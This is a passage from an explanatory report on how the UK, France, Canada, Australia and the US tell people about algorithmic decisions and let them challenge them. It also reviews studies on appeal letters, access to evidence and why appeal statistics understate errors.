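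People kept their right of appeal after the change because that right comes from benefit law. DWP has told Parliament that all its benefit processes include a review or appeal, even where data protection law does not require one (Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*). But the change removed useful information from the charter, which DWP relies on to inform people. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether claimants are told when algorithmic tools assess their claims, the minister Andrew Western referred him to the charter (Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025)).

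The current version, DWP's *Personal information charter*, says that people have rights over solely automated decisions and that DWP will tell them more if it makes one. Its last listed update was in September 2025, before the new law took effect, and it still lists the three old exceptions. It also says that DWP does not use AI "to replace human judgement to determine or deny a payment", which does not rule out using AI to choose whose payments staff examine.

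The missing words would matter less if every decision notice explained how to appeal. Benefit regulations already require DWP to tell people about their right to appeal and to a written statement of reasons. But *You reap what you code* (2023), a study of Universal Credit by the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), found notices that gave inadequate reasons or described appeal rights inaccurately. DWP also froze people's online journals after closing their claims, so they could no longer use them to request a review and had to phone, write or make a new claim. CPAG recommended keeping the journals open for at least another month to give people time to request a review.

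## What France, Canada, Australia and the United States require agencies to tell people

Data protection law usually gives people a right to human intervention only when software makes the decision alone. France, Canada, Australia and the United States also have rules specifically for government, which can apply even when a member of staff makes the final decision.

| Country | When the rule applies | What the agency must offer | If the agency does not comply |
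|---|---|---|---|
| France | A decision about an individual rests on algorithmic processing | A statement in the decision, and the algorithm's rules on request | A fully automated decision without the statement is void |
| Canada | Software makes or helps to make an administrative decision | Notice beforehand, an explanation afterwards, and details of any route to challenge | Internal sanctions for departments and officials |
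| Australia | AI "materially influenced" an action with a legal or significant effect | Notice of the AI's role and of how to challenge the action | The guidance sets no penalty |
| United States | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect | Human review and a chance to appeal, but no general notice | The agency must stop using the AI, unless it grants a waiver |

### The French statement

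France's main rule comes from its Digital Republic Act of 2016. When an agency bases a decision about an individual on algorithmic processing, it must state this explicitly in the decision. The rule applies even if a member of staff made the final decision, and it covers simple formulas as well as AI.

A decree requires the statement to give the purpose of the processing and explain how the person can ask for the rules behind it. The statement must also explain how to complain to the Commission for Access to Administrative Documents, an independent body, if the agency refuses. An invented example might read: "We used an algorithm to calculate your housing grant. To find out which rules it follows and how they applied to you, write to this office. If we refuse or do not reply within a month, you can go to the Commission."

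A person who asks is entitled to an intelligible account of

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- the data it used and where they came from;
- its parameters and any weights, as applied to that person's case;
- the operations it carried out.

A right to the details of their own cases, like the one in France, would have helped people in Idaho understand the cuts to their care budgets. But the French right does not cover secrets protected by law, so a company that owned the formula could still object.

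Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without the statement has been void, and the person does not have to prove that the result was wrong. The agency can usually make the same decision again with the statement added, so a successful challenge on this ground may only delay the result. If a member of staff took part in the decision, the statement is still compulsory, but omitting it does not automatically make the decision void.

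The penalty also depends on somebody noticing the omission. People who get a letter that doesn't mention an algorithm may have no reason to suspect one was used.

French law protects the review stage more directly by barring agencies from using software alone to decide an administrative appeal, in which a person asks the administration to reconsider a decision. In 2018 the Constitutional Council, which checks whether laws comply with the constitution, also ruled that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control.

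The exceptions include information whose disclosure would hamper the investigation or prevention of offences, which could cover some fraud detection. Another exception applies to Parcoursup, the national platform for applying to university. Universities can use their own software to help rank applicants, and a special law exempts them from including the statement in their decisions. Rejected applicants can ask for the criteria and the reasons. After a students' union challenged the arrangement, the Constitutional Council ruled in April 2020 that each university must also publish its criteria after the admissions round and disclose how far it used algorithms.

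### Which systems Canada's directive covers

Canada's rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration. New systems have had to comply since April 2020, and the latest amendments date from 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

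The directive also covers partly automated decisions. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies if software shows an officer a score, a recommendation or even a summary of a client's information while the officer is deciding. Launching an investigation into someone's conduct itself counts as a decision.

The guide excludes spam filters, chatbots that direct people to government websites, and systems that route emails to an employee or inbox based on keywords. It also excludes software that only does calculations or applies clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. Excluding such software makes sense if it follows the law correctly, but HMRC's State Pension error was in this kind of calculation.

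The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, because the agency's own legislation excludes it. Systems developed or bought before April 2020 are also exempt until a department significantly modifies them, for example by using them on a new group of clients. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on managing AI risks in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply. This probably refers to systems the directive already covered when it was amended in 2025.

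### How a department grades its own system

Before using a system, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that places it on one of four levels. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. Answers to 65 questions about risk give a raw score of up to 169, and 41 questions about safeguards give a separate score of up to 75. If the department gets at least 80% of the points for safeguards, which is 60, it can take 15% off the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, sets the level:

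- Level I (little or no impact): up to 25%
- Level II (moderate): 26% to 50%
- Level III (high): 51% to 75%
- Level IV (very high): 76% or more

At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. At Levels I and II, the software may decide alone.

Suppose a system for assessing benefit claims has a raw score of 90. That is 90 ÷ 169, or 53%, which puts it on Level III. If the department also scores 60 for safeguards, the calculation becomes

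90 × 0.85 ÷ 169 = 45%,

and the system drops to Level II. The department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. Some of the safeguards that earn these points, such as audit trails and a recourse process, do help people to challenge a result. But they come into play after the decision, while a human decision-maker might have prevented the mistake.

When scoring its system, a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for something it cannot confirm. But it also means that a department that knows little about its system's risks can end up on a lower level than one that has studied them.

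### What Canadians are told, and what they can do about it

The duties become stricter at higher levels. Under the version of the directive in force in 2024, a department didn't have to give advance notice for a Level I system and only had to publish a general explanation. From Level II, it had to post a plain-language notice wherever it dealt with the public, including online, in person, by mail and by phone. It also had to give a meaningful explanation to anyone refused a benefit or service.

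This duty may not cover people who lose out without a formal refusal. Canada's employment department has a tool that identifies employment insurance cases in which a recalculation would make no difference. If staff skip those cases and the tool is wrong about one, the claimant keeps getting the wrong amount and never receives a refusal that would trigger an explanation.

In November 2024 officials circulated proposed amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The draft would have extended advance notice to Level I. People refused a benefit by a system at Level II or above would have learned the main factors behind the output, such as scores or weights, and how officers had used it. Departments would also have had to

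- make recourse "timely, effective, and easy to access";
- record complaints and the cases in which staff overrode the system;
- use those records to find and correct faults.

Recording complaints and overrides could have helped with faults like Robodebt's, where the department settled individual cases without questioning its method.

The final amendments may differ from the draft. *Directive* (Mabkhout, 2026), a legal article on the amended version, describes the recourse clause as a duty to provide all the available ways to challenge a decision. That does not help a person if the programme has no good appeal route.

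If a department ignores the directive, the Treasury Board, which approves departments' funding, could withhold it, and the senior official responsible for the programme could face consequences. But as Mabkhout points out, somebody has to decide to impose these penalties, and the directive gives the people affected no concrete remedy. They can still ask a court to review the decision under ordinary administrative law. Mabkhout also criticises the directive for requiring a human decision at the higher levels without addressing automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

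### What the Canadian register leaves out

Departments have to publish their impact assessments, but Mabkhout found only 32 on the government's open data portal in 2026. The federal AI register, which the government first published in November 2025, lists more than 400 systems.

Many of those systems make no decisions about people or are not yet in use, so the gap is smaller than it looks. A fairer comparison might be with the roughly 88 registered systems (21.4%) that use personal information. Some of these would not need an assessment either, but 32 assessments still looks low.

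The register itself is not much help to someone who wants to challenge a decision. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries. They found plenty about what the systems can do and how much time they should save, but little about

- how staff check an output or override it;
- what training staff receive;
- how uncertain the outputs are;
- whether the department has completed an impact assessment.

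Government employees are the intended users of about 86% of the systems, but these systems can still affect the public. The border agency's SSAName3, for example, searches for names across several datasets and flags travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register. It is unclear from the entry whether a flag is only advice or obliges an officer to stop someone, which a traveller would need to know to dispute a search.

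Chinook, a tool that immigration staff have used to process visa and permit applications, is not listed in the register under that name. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the government had left it out or listed it under another name. Their study relied on the register's own descriptions, so it shows what the public can find out, not how well staff supervise the systems.

The government's consultation on the register in early 2026 drew similar complaints. According to Head Topics' *Ottawa Updates Federal AI Register Amid Union Training Concerns*, respondents said departments described human oversight inconsistently or left the fields blank. They also found the label "AI-assisted" too vague, because it could mean the software made a suggestion or more or less decided the case. The government was preparing an update in December 2026.

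### Australia's test of "material influence"

Australia's guidance is part of its instructions for assessing the impact of government AI. The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to notify people when AI has "materially influenced" an administrative action that has a legal or significant effect on them. This includes cases in which

- AI carried out the whole action, or one step of it, with little or no human oversight;
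- AI was likely to influence a member of staff, for instance by recommending a decision or supplying substantial analysis.

Under the Australian guidance, failing to act can also count as an action. The guidance could apply, for example, if the British Foreign Office's email tool were used in Australia and staff ignored a plea for help because the tool had marked it as needing no response.

The agency should tell the person that AI materially influenced the action, what review rights they have and how to use them. The notice should not be "complex, lengthy, legalistic or vague". The agency can give the notice with the decision or earlier, for example by asking applicants to acknowledge that it will use AI to assess them. Early notice is fairer to people who would rather not apply on those terms. But someone refused months later may have forgotten it, so a good decision letter would repeat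 it.

An earlier pilot version gave the "denial" of services such as housing or health care as an example of a significant effect. The Digital Transformation Agency now refers to any effect on the provision of critical services, which could include a delay or reduction. Agencies must also make sure that a staff member can answer questions about the AI's part in an action if the case reaches a court or tribunal, which would have been useful in Michigan's fraud appeals.

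The guidance tells agencies not to treat their use of AI as a reason to restrict existing review rights, but it creates no new ones. It covers only AI, so it would probably not have applied to Robodebt's income averaging. The aged care tool, the most disputed system now in use in Australia, applies fixed rules and may well fall outside the guidance too.

Australia's Parliament amended the Privacy Act in 2024 to add a broader rule. From 10 December 2026, organisations, including federal agencies, must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty covers any computer program that makes a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one, if the decision could significantly affect someone. A program that only does simple arithmetic can therefore count. But few people read a privacy policy when they get a bill.

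The Attorney-General's Department is also working on a legal framework for automated decisions across government, as the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended. Its public consultation, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, included nine questions on transparency and safeguards. If the framework covers all automated decisions, it could provide safeguards for the rule-based systems that the AI guidance leaves out.

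### The American memorandum on high-impact AI

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The memorandum sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Uses presumed to be high-impact include deciding claims for federal benefits and detecting benefit fraud.

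People affected by such a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies can use their existing appeal procedures for this, and should avoid burdening people unnecessarily.

M-25-21 does not include a general requirement for agencies to tell people when AI played a part in a decision. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, which M-25-21 replaced, required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them. Someone who loses a federal benefit is still entitled to reasons under the constitutional guarantee of due process. But if they do not know that AI was involved, they are unlikely to ask whether an AI error affected the decision.

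An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system if the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary. Outsiders can examine that summary, but the officer who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants to use the system. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using high-impact AI that lacked them.

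The public inventory of US federal AI gives only a partial picture of what agencies have done. In mid-2026, *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 16 national and international registers. The US inventory had 3,611 records and had fields for more types of information than any other register, including whether people could appeal. But on average agencies had filled in only 54.9% of the fields the study examined, the lowest rate of any register, and they often left the appeals field blank.

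Many of the blanks may be harmless. NASA supplied 14.6% of the records, and much of its AI involves no applicants who could appeal. Also, 44.6% of the systems were still in development. A better measure would be how many high-impact systems already in use have a working appeal route.

The American register and the British ATRS template both have a field for appeals, although Das and Guha count only the American one. In some British records, that field contains only "not applicable".

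The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it would not have stopped Michigan, Idaho or Arkansas from using the systems that led to lawsuits there. It is more relevant to Medicare's WISeR programme, which is federal.

### Which decisions each rule reaches

Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* compares how different legal systems would treat two invented cases. In the first, which draws on a real Dutch case, a restaurant owner called Mrs Ratatouille applies online for a pandemic grant. The website displays a message that she does not qualify, but gives no reason and does not let her correct her form or apply again. In the second, Ms Tramp applies to a local authority for a licence to run a newspaper kiosk. An AI program gives an opinion, and an official refuses the licence.

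A rule limited to full automation, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, protects Mrs Ratatouille but usually not Ms Tramp. Quebec's law is similarly limited. According to Blakes (2026), a Canadian law firm, public bodies and companies there must tell people when software alone makes a decision using their personal information, however minor the effect. People can then ask for the reasons and the main factors, correct the data, and put their case to someone who can review the decision. Ms Tramp would get none of this if the official had really considered her application.

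The French and Canadian rules could cover both Ms Tramp and Mrs Ratatouille. The Australian guidance would cover Ms Tramp, because a human decided her application with advice from AI. It might not cover Mrs Ratatouille, because the website that refused her applied fixed rules rather than AI. A rule limited to AI can therefore exclude more people than a rule limited to fully automated decisions.

The table applies the four government rules to real systems from the earlier cases, as if each country had used them.

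| System | France | Canada | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's automatic fraud findings | Probably | Yes; fixed rules replaced an examiner's judgement | Probably not AI | Probably not AI |
| HMRC's State Pension figures | Yes | No; only a calculation | Not AI | Not AI |
| Australia's aged care funding levels | Yes | Arguable; the law sets the method, but it replaces an assessor's judgement | Probably not AI | Probably not AI |
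| DWP's model for choosing claims to review | Doubtful; the choice may not be a decision | Probably; scoring clients counts | Arguable; depends on the effect | Probably, if the review counts as fraud detection |

Canada's directive would therefore probably cover DWP's model, although Britain's own rules on solely automated decisions probably do not.

Rules that cover AI-assisted decisions leave agencies to make a difficult judgement about when the rules apply. Canada's test is the easiest to apply, since a department checks whether an officer saw the output while deciding. Australian agencies must judge whether AI was "likely to influence" the action, and American ones whether it was a "principal basis" for the decision. Agencies in both countries have a reason to conclude that the test was not met, because they then have less to do.

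Agencies could test whether software materially influences their staff's decisions. Suppose an agency takes cases where the software recommends refusal and hides the recommendation from staff in a random sample of them. Staff approve 80% of that sample, but only 50% of similar cases where they can see the recommendation. The software has then changed about 30 in every 100 of these decisions, which is material influence by any sensible reading, even though a person signed them all.

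A broad rule can also lead to uninformative notices. If every letter mentions that software "may have assisted" with the decision, readers will soon ignore it, and the few whose cases the software got wrong will not know they have more reason to object. France deals with this by giving people the right to learn how far an algorithm contributed to a decision, but only if they ask. A decision letter could include this information from the start, for example: "Our software recommended refusing your application because your declared income was above the limit. An officer checked your payslips and agreed."

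## What studies show about the use and effect of challenges

Most rules on automated decisions require agencies to give people more information, but this does not guarantee that people will challenge wrong decisions or that their challenges will succeed. Researchers have interviewed people about what they would need, tested which procedures seem fair, sent people different letters to see who appeals, and compared the results of court cases. Much of this work concerns private companies or decisions made by humans, so it applies only partly to automated decisions by public bodies.

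### What people would want from a letter

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people about Amsterdam's planned system for finding illegal holiday rentals. When a neighbour or rental platform reported an address, software would estimate the probability that the owner was letting it illegally. Officials would then decide whether to investigate. The pandemic delayed data collection, and the city had still not deployed the system by January 2024.

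All the participants had rented out their homes, mostly in the Netherlands or Spain. The researchers showed each participant a letter that appeared to come from their own city. It gave a first warning, mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750 and told them to phone within six weeks if they disagreed. It also said that the city used AI, and it gave a case number to look up on the city's algorithm register. Participants then read an information sheet about the system and their own risk score.

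All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and they could not really tell from the sheet. It listed how much each piece of data had added to the score, such as 3.87 for the street code and 2.5 for whether the report was anonymous. Such figures are of little use to owners who have a licence or have never let their home. "Don't give me these numbers," one participant said, and asked what rule they had broken.

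Participants would dispute different things depending on the situation they imagined. They would accept a warning backed by evidence if they had broken the rules, and would want to clear up the mistake if they had a licence. Some wanted to question the system itself, but only if they had never rented out the home, because it is hard to prove that something did not happen.

The information participants wanted also depended on how much they knew about AI. Those who knew little mostly had no interest in how the system worked, because they could not see how that would help them. Those who knew more asked about the data, including possible bias and breaches of privacy. Only people who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to examine the model's weights or how the city had developed it. One participant sensibly suggested giving everyone a simple account of their own case first and the details at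 the end.

Participants generally preferred a human reviewer. They thought a person, unlike software, could deal with unclear cases and change the result. They wanted the reviewer to listen and help find a solution, and many thought the reviewer should understand AI. Many also asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, since the city would know far more than they did. They disagreed about whether to communicate by phone or another way, but all wanted it to take little effort.

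Some participants said they would challenge the system only as part of a group, which could compare cases and spot repeated mistakes. They agreed that correcting the software's errors was not their job. A few wanted compensation for their time if the system wrongly flagged them, and one proposed that the city talk to people before sending any warning.

These participants were probably better equipped than most people who receive such letters. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and none faced a real penalty. Even so, a few admitted that they would not have read the information sheet if the interview had not required them to. A link to an algorithm register may therefore be of little help to people who have just been threatened with a fine.

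### Whether a procedure seems fair

*Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), a dissertation by the lead researcher on the Amsterdam interviews, describes an online experiment that varied explanations, human involvement and appeals to separate their effects. It measured informational fairness (whether people think they received a proper explanation) and procedural fairness (whether they think the process was fair).

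Explanations and the chance to appeal improved these ratings, but human oversight had no detectable effect. In a later study, Yurrita Semperena found that human intervention made decisions seem fairer, though the effect depended on who the decision-maker was, what type of model they used and where the data came from. Simply telling people that a human was involved may not reassure them.

The evidence on explanations is also mixed. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier research, describes a study in which explaining a news recommendation system made it seem fairer. In another, explanations made a system seem fairer when they showed equal treatment and less fair when they showed unequal treatment. A third found that the degree of transparency made no significant difference.

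A fall in perceived fairness can therefore be a good sign. If Australia had clearly explained Robodebt's income averaging, people would probably have thought the scheme less fair, and rightly so. A friendly letter about a faulty decision could improve ratings while leaving the decision uncorrected. These experiments measured opinions about a procedure. To learn whether it corrects errors, researchers would have to follow real decisions and check the results.

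### Do better letters lead to more appeals?

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Nevada DETR Case Study* (2024) describes tests of the letters that Nevada's unemployment agency sends about people's eligibility. The researchers compared the original letter with three new versions in a randomised online trial, and also tested them in person. The first version used plain language, the second added a clearer design, and the third added a friendly, encouraging tone. The version with plain language alone worked best.

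The Nevada trial measured how well people understood the letter, not whether they asked for a review. Clearer letters could prompt some appeals and prevent others. Someone refused because of a wrong figure might notice the error and appeal, while someone correctly refused might understand why and decide not to.

A much larger trial in Dallas County, Texas, did measure appeals. Property tax there depends on the value of the home. The county's appraisal office cannot afford to inspect every home, so it uses a largely automated process to estimate values, with statistical models and data such as recent sales. Owners have about a month to file a "protest", which staff or a review board consider.

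Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2020), in *My Taxes are Too Darn High*, randomly divided 78,462 households into groups. They sent letters from the University of Texas at Dallas to 50,394 households and nothing to the rest. The basic letter explained how to protest online or by post and gave the address of a website with step-by-step instructions. A fuller letter also included an argument that owners could copy into the form, based on a similar home nearby that had recently sold for less than the county's valuation of their own home. It added that they might not need a hearing and that there was no penalty for missing one.

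| Group | Share who protested without an agent |
|---|---|
| No letter | 8.7% |
| Basic letter | About 10.5% |
| Fuller letter | About 12.2% |

For every 1,000 households sent the fuller letter, about 35 more protested than would have otherwise, and 26 of those protests succeeded. The extra protests succeeded almost as often as those from households that received no letter (75% compared with 78%).

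Both letters reminded owners of the deadline, but the fuller one had about twice the effect because it also helped them prepare their case, which was one of the hardest parts of the process. The figures include households that never received or read the letter. Nathan and colleagues estimate that the fuller letter raised the protest rate by 4.98 percentage points among households that received and read it.

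They also put a price on the effort of protesting, using a Texas rule that caps how fast the taxable value of a main home can rise. Once a valuation is above the cap, a small reduction saves the owner nothing. By comparing households just above and just below the cap, the researchers calculated that an extra $100 in potential savings raised the protest rate by 2.14 points. The fuller letter therefore had the same effect as increasing the potential savings by

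4.98 ÷ 2.14 × $100 = about $232.

Avoiding the effort of protesting must be worth at least this much to people, since the letter did not remove all of that effort. This helps explain why people may not challenge small errors, such as the one in State Pension figures, even when the appeal is free.

Other information can influence the decision to appeal. Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025), in *Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?*, found that telling owners how much they could expect to gain affected whether they appealed, but telling them how many similar households appealed did not. Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2024), in *Paying Your Fair Share*, found that owners became less likely to appeal when they learned that other households paid a higher average tax rate than they had thought. An agency could therefore discourage appeals with a true statement that has no bearing on whether its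 decision was right.

The Dallas trials are encouraging, but benefit claimants may respond differently. They may be ill or have no money to live on, and they may fear the agency that pays them. The letters also came from a university, which people may trust more than the office whose decision they are disputing.

One trial involved people who had been refused benefits, though humans had made the decisions. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Letters to denied disability applicants about employment support programs* (2019) covers about 88,000 people whom the US Social Security Administration had turned down for disability benefits. Within 30 days of the refusal, the agency sent half of them a letter about help with finding work. The letter made no difference to appeals after an initial refusal or a first review. Among people whom a judge had refused, the study reports that it raised the appeal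 rate by about 2.3 percentage points. It is unclear why a letter about jobs had this effect.

None of these trials tested the effect of adding a phone number. Australia added one to its Robodebt letters in 2017, but it soon changed the deadline, wording and delivery method too, so the effect of the number can't be isolated. An agency could test this quite cheaply by including the number in a random selection of letters for a few weeks, provided that everyone could still find it elsewhere. It should count successful challenges as well as calls.

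### Who appeals

In Dallas County, 42% of households with homes worth more than $500,000 protested, compared with 8.9% of those with homes worth less than $100,000. Owners of expensive homes can save more tax, but money does not explain all the differences. Nathan and colleagues found that Hispanic households were 3.61 percentage points less likely to protest directly than white households that owed the same amount. Households with members aged 40 or under were 5.22 percentage points more likely to protest directly than comparable households with members aged 65 or over. Older owners were also more likely to protest by post and less likely to do so online, so an online-only system would probably widen the age gap.

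People may not appeal because they do not know how or because they expect unfair treatment. *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals* (Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon, 2024) used a survey experiment with homeowners in Indiana and found that both reasons contributed to lower appeal rates among minority owners. Better instructions can help people who do not know how to appeal but may do little for those who expect unfair treatment.

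AI could provide some of the help that people now pay agents for. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) gave 645 Dallas households access to a website with instructions and evidence for an appeal. Half also had a chatbot to answer questions about their own case, and 78% of those households used it. The share who appealed without a human agent was 41.4% with the website alone and 50.5% with the chatbot. The chatbot seems to have helped mainly by letting people judge the evidence and decide what to do with it.

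The increase was smaller among less advantaged households. The trial was too small to measure these differences precisely, but they suggest that a helpful tool can widen existing gaps. The participants were also unusually interested in appealing. The trial in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* recruited them with 45,200 postcards, and fewer than 2% of the households invited took part. The chatbot may do much less for someone who would not have visited the website.

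### Access to evidence in 168 legal cases

Even people who challenge a result may lack the means to show that it is wrong. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examines 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in employment, credit, housing, health care, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms. It distinguishes five ways a challenge can fail.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
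| Opacity | An applicant is refused without a reason |
| Explanation without evidence | A person learns that her risk score was 0.73 but cannot check it |
| Evidence without a forum | A platform shows when it removed a post but offers no appeal |
| A forum without standards | Reviewers can decide as they like, with no published criteria |
| Standards without remedies | A credit bureau admits an error but does not correct the record |

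Most laws concentrate on helping people understand the reason for a decision. Stewart argues that access to evidence deserves more attention, because people who understand the stated reason still have to show that it is wrong. This evidence could be the data the system used, comparable cases, or a way to test how the system responds.

People who had at least some access to such evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases (93%), compared with one of 11 (9%) for those without it. Another 48 cases were still in progress. The quality of the explanation seemed to make little difference. People with access to evidence won more than 90% of the time whether the explanation was detailed, vague or missing. Four people got a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all of them lost.

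However, the study cannot show that access to evidence caused the success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers often decline cases they cannot prove, and people may drop a case when the evidence turns out to be against them. Companies may settle to avoid revealing damaging documents. A strong case can also persuade a judge to order disclosure, so its strength may explain both the access and the win.

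The group without access is also very small, and some of its cases failed for other reasons. The case list includes three lawsuits by Uber and Lyft drivers that ended because their contracts required private arbitration. Without a court case, the drivers probably also lost the chance to obtain evidence. Better access to the software's data would not have removed the arbitration clause.

Stewart classified all the cases alone, then reclassified 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same answer on access to evidence in 47. This shows that the method was fairly consistent, but a second researcher might have classified the cases differently. The paper also contains discrepancies. It discusses a case about LinkedIn's salary estimates as one with access to evidence, but lists it elsewhere as one without. One table has 11 resolved cases without access and another has 13.

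"Success" also includes settlements of at least $50,000, court orders and regulators' findings, as well as corrected decisions. A company could pay a settlement and keep using the same system. The 93% figure therefore doesn't show how often an ordinary person would win a benefit appeal after seeing the file. The study does give good reason to treat evidence as a separate need. The four people who lost despite detailed explanations are a useful warning, but four cases are too few to prove much.

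Some agencies already share evidence without being asked. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how Amsterdam enforces its parking rules. Cars with cameras scan number plates, and software checks whether the driver has paid. If not, a person looks at four photos for a reason to excuse the driver, such as unloading, before the system issues a fine. The driver then has six weeks to appeal on a website that shows the photos of the car and its surroundings, so someone who was unloading can point to the open boot in the picture.

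### Letting people test the system

Photos are little help when the dispute is about how a model weighs several facts. Stewart proposes giving people a right to test the system with changed inputs. It would work like this:

1. The organisation tells a person about an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a significant part.
2. Within 30 days, the person can ask for access to a test version of the system.
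3. They change one or more inputs and see whether the score or result changes.
4. If an apparently irrelevant change makes a large difference, they can use the result as grounds for appeal.
5. The organisation must justify the difference to an independent decision-maker.

In the paper's invented example, an employer's software rejects Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, because she scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer now has to explain why the year should matter, although the result does not prove unlawful discrimination.

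Stewart's proposal would let people choose which changes to test, instead of relying on the organisation to pick one change that would have led to approval. For example, someone accused of fraud in Michigan could have changed their answer from "I needed the money" to "Other" and seen that this removed the automatic fraud finding.

The organisation would have to keep the version of the system that made the decision. Otherwise, a person might test an updated model that no longer has the fault. If the organisation had deleted the old version, the appeal would start with a presumption in the person's favour.

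People could use the tests to cheat by finding out which answers lead to approval and then giving those answers falsely. Stewart would limit each person to 50 tests, which he or she estimates would reveal less than 1% of the possible combinations in a typical system. Stewart also points out that campaigners in the United States have tested landlords for discrimination since 1968, by sending applicants who differ only in a characteristic such as race, and that this has not caused widespread gaming.

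The limit would protect a complicated model better than a simple one. Suppose a system refuses anyone whose monthly income is above a secret threshold between £0 and £5,000. Each test at the middle of the remaining range would halve it, so a person could find the threshold to the nearest pound in 13 tests. This would matter for fraud detection, where people could pool their results to learn how to avoid suspicion, but not for most benefits, because their income thresholds are public. Stewart would therefore let only licensed representatives or regulators test fraud detection systems.

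An organisation could also cheat, as some carmakers did on emissions tests, by making its test version fair while the live system kept discriminating. Regulators would have to make unannounced checks and compare the two versions.

Cost is a harder objection to settle. Stewart estimates how many people would use the tests from disputes over American credit reports. About 200 million consumers file 8 million disputes a year, a rate of 4%, and each dispute costs roughly $5 to $10 to handle. If an agency refused a million claims and 4% of those people asked for tests at $10 each, handling the requests would cost $400,000, on top of the cost of building the test system and keeping old versions. The estimate is low partly because it assumes that few people would use the tests.

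Many people would also struggle to work out what to test. Stewart suggests that organisations run a standard set of tests on request and explain the results in plain language, with publicly funded experts for difficult cases. This would help, but it would still leave out people who do not open the first letter. Public bodies would also need staff to deal with the results. After interviewing 17 civil servants in Amsterdam, Alfrink and colleagues concluded that cities need more capacity to develop and run AI responsibly.

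### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

In Michigan, there were many errors but few appeals. In the Dallas trial, many owners who would not otherwise have protested had cases they could win. A calculation shows how misleading the number of appeals can be as a measure of errors.

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 automated decisions, and 1,000 of them are wrong. Of the people who receive a wrong decision, 5% appeal. Of those who receive a correct one, 1% appeal, because they mistakenly think it is wrong or hope to win anyway. Reviewers uphold 80% of the justified appeals and none of the others.

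- Justified appeals: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50
- Unjustified appeals: 9,000 × 0.01 = 90
- Decisions reversed: 50 × 0.8 = 40
- Overturn rate: 40 ÷ 140 = 29%
- Share of errors corrected: 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4%

The agency could truthfully report that only 1.4% of people appealed and that it upheld 71% of the challenged decisions, even though it had left 960 wrong decisions in place.

The same appeal figures could also come from a much better or worse system. In each row of the next table, the agency receives 50 justified and 90 unjustified appeals and reverses 40 decisions.

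| Wrong decisions out of 10,000 | Share of wrongly decided people who appeal | Overturn rate | Share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 29% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 29% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 2.5% | 29% | 2% |

Nobody could distinguish these three agencies using their appeal statistics, because the overturn rate describes only the decisions people challenged, which are not a random sample of all decisions.

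The overturn rate can also fall when the process improves. Suppose the second agency sends a clearer letter, and appeals rise to 10% of the people with wrong decisions and 3% of the others. It now gets 100 justified appeals and 270 unjustified ones, and reverses 80 decisions. The agency has corrected twice as many errors, but its overturn rate has dropped from 29% to 22%, so judging the letters by that rate would lead it to return to the old one.

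A successful appeal does not always prove that the original decision was wrong. Home values are uncertain, and Nathan and colleagues found that some Dallas owners protested even when an independent estimate suggested that the county had undervalued their home. Officials may agree to a reduction because the owner has found one cheaper house nearby. Errors are usually easier to define in benefit cases, but reviewers can still wrongly uphold or overturn a decision.

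To find out how many decisions are wrong, the agency has to check a random sample, including decisions that nobody challenged. Suppose it checks 400 of the 10,000 and finds 40 errors. Its best estimate of the error rate is 10%, with a margin of about 3 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400) = 0.029.

There are probably between 700 and 1,300 errors. If appeals corrected 40, that is only about 3% to 6% of them. The audit rules out the first and third agencies in the table.

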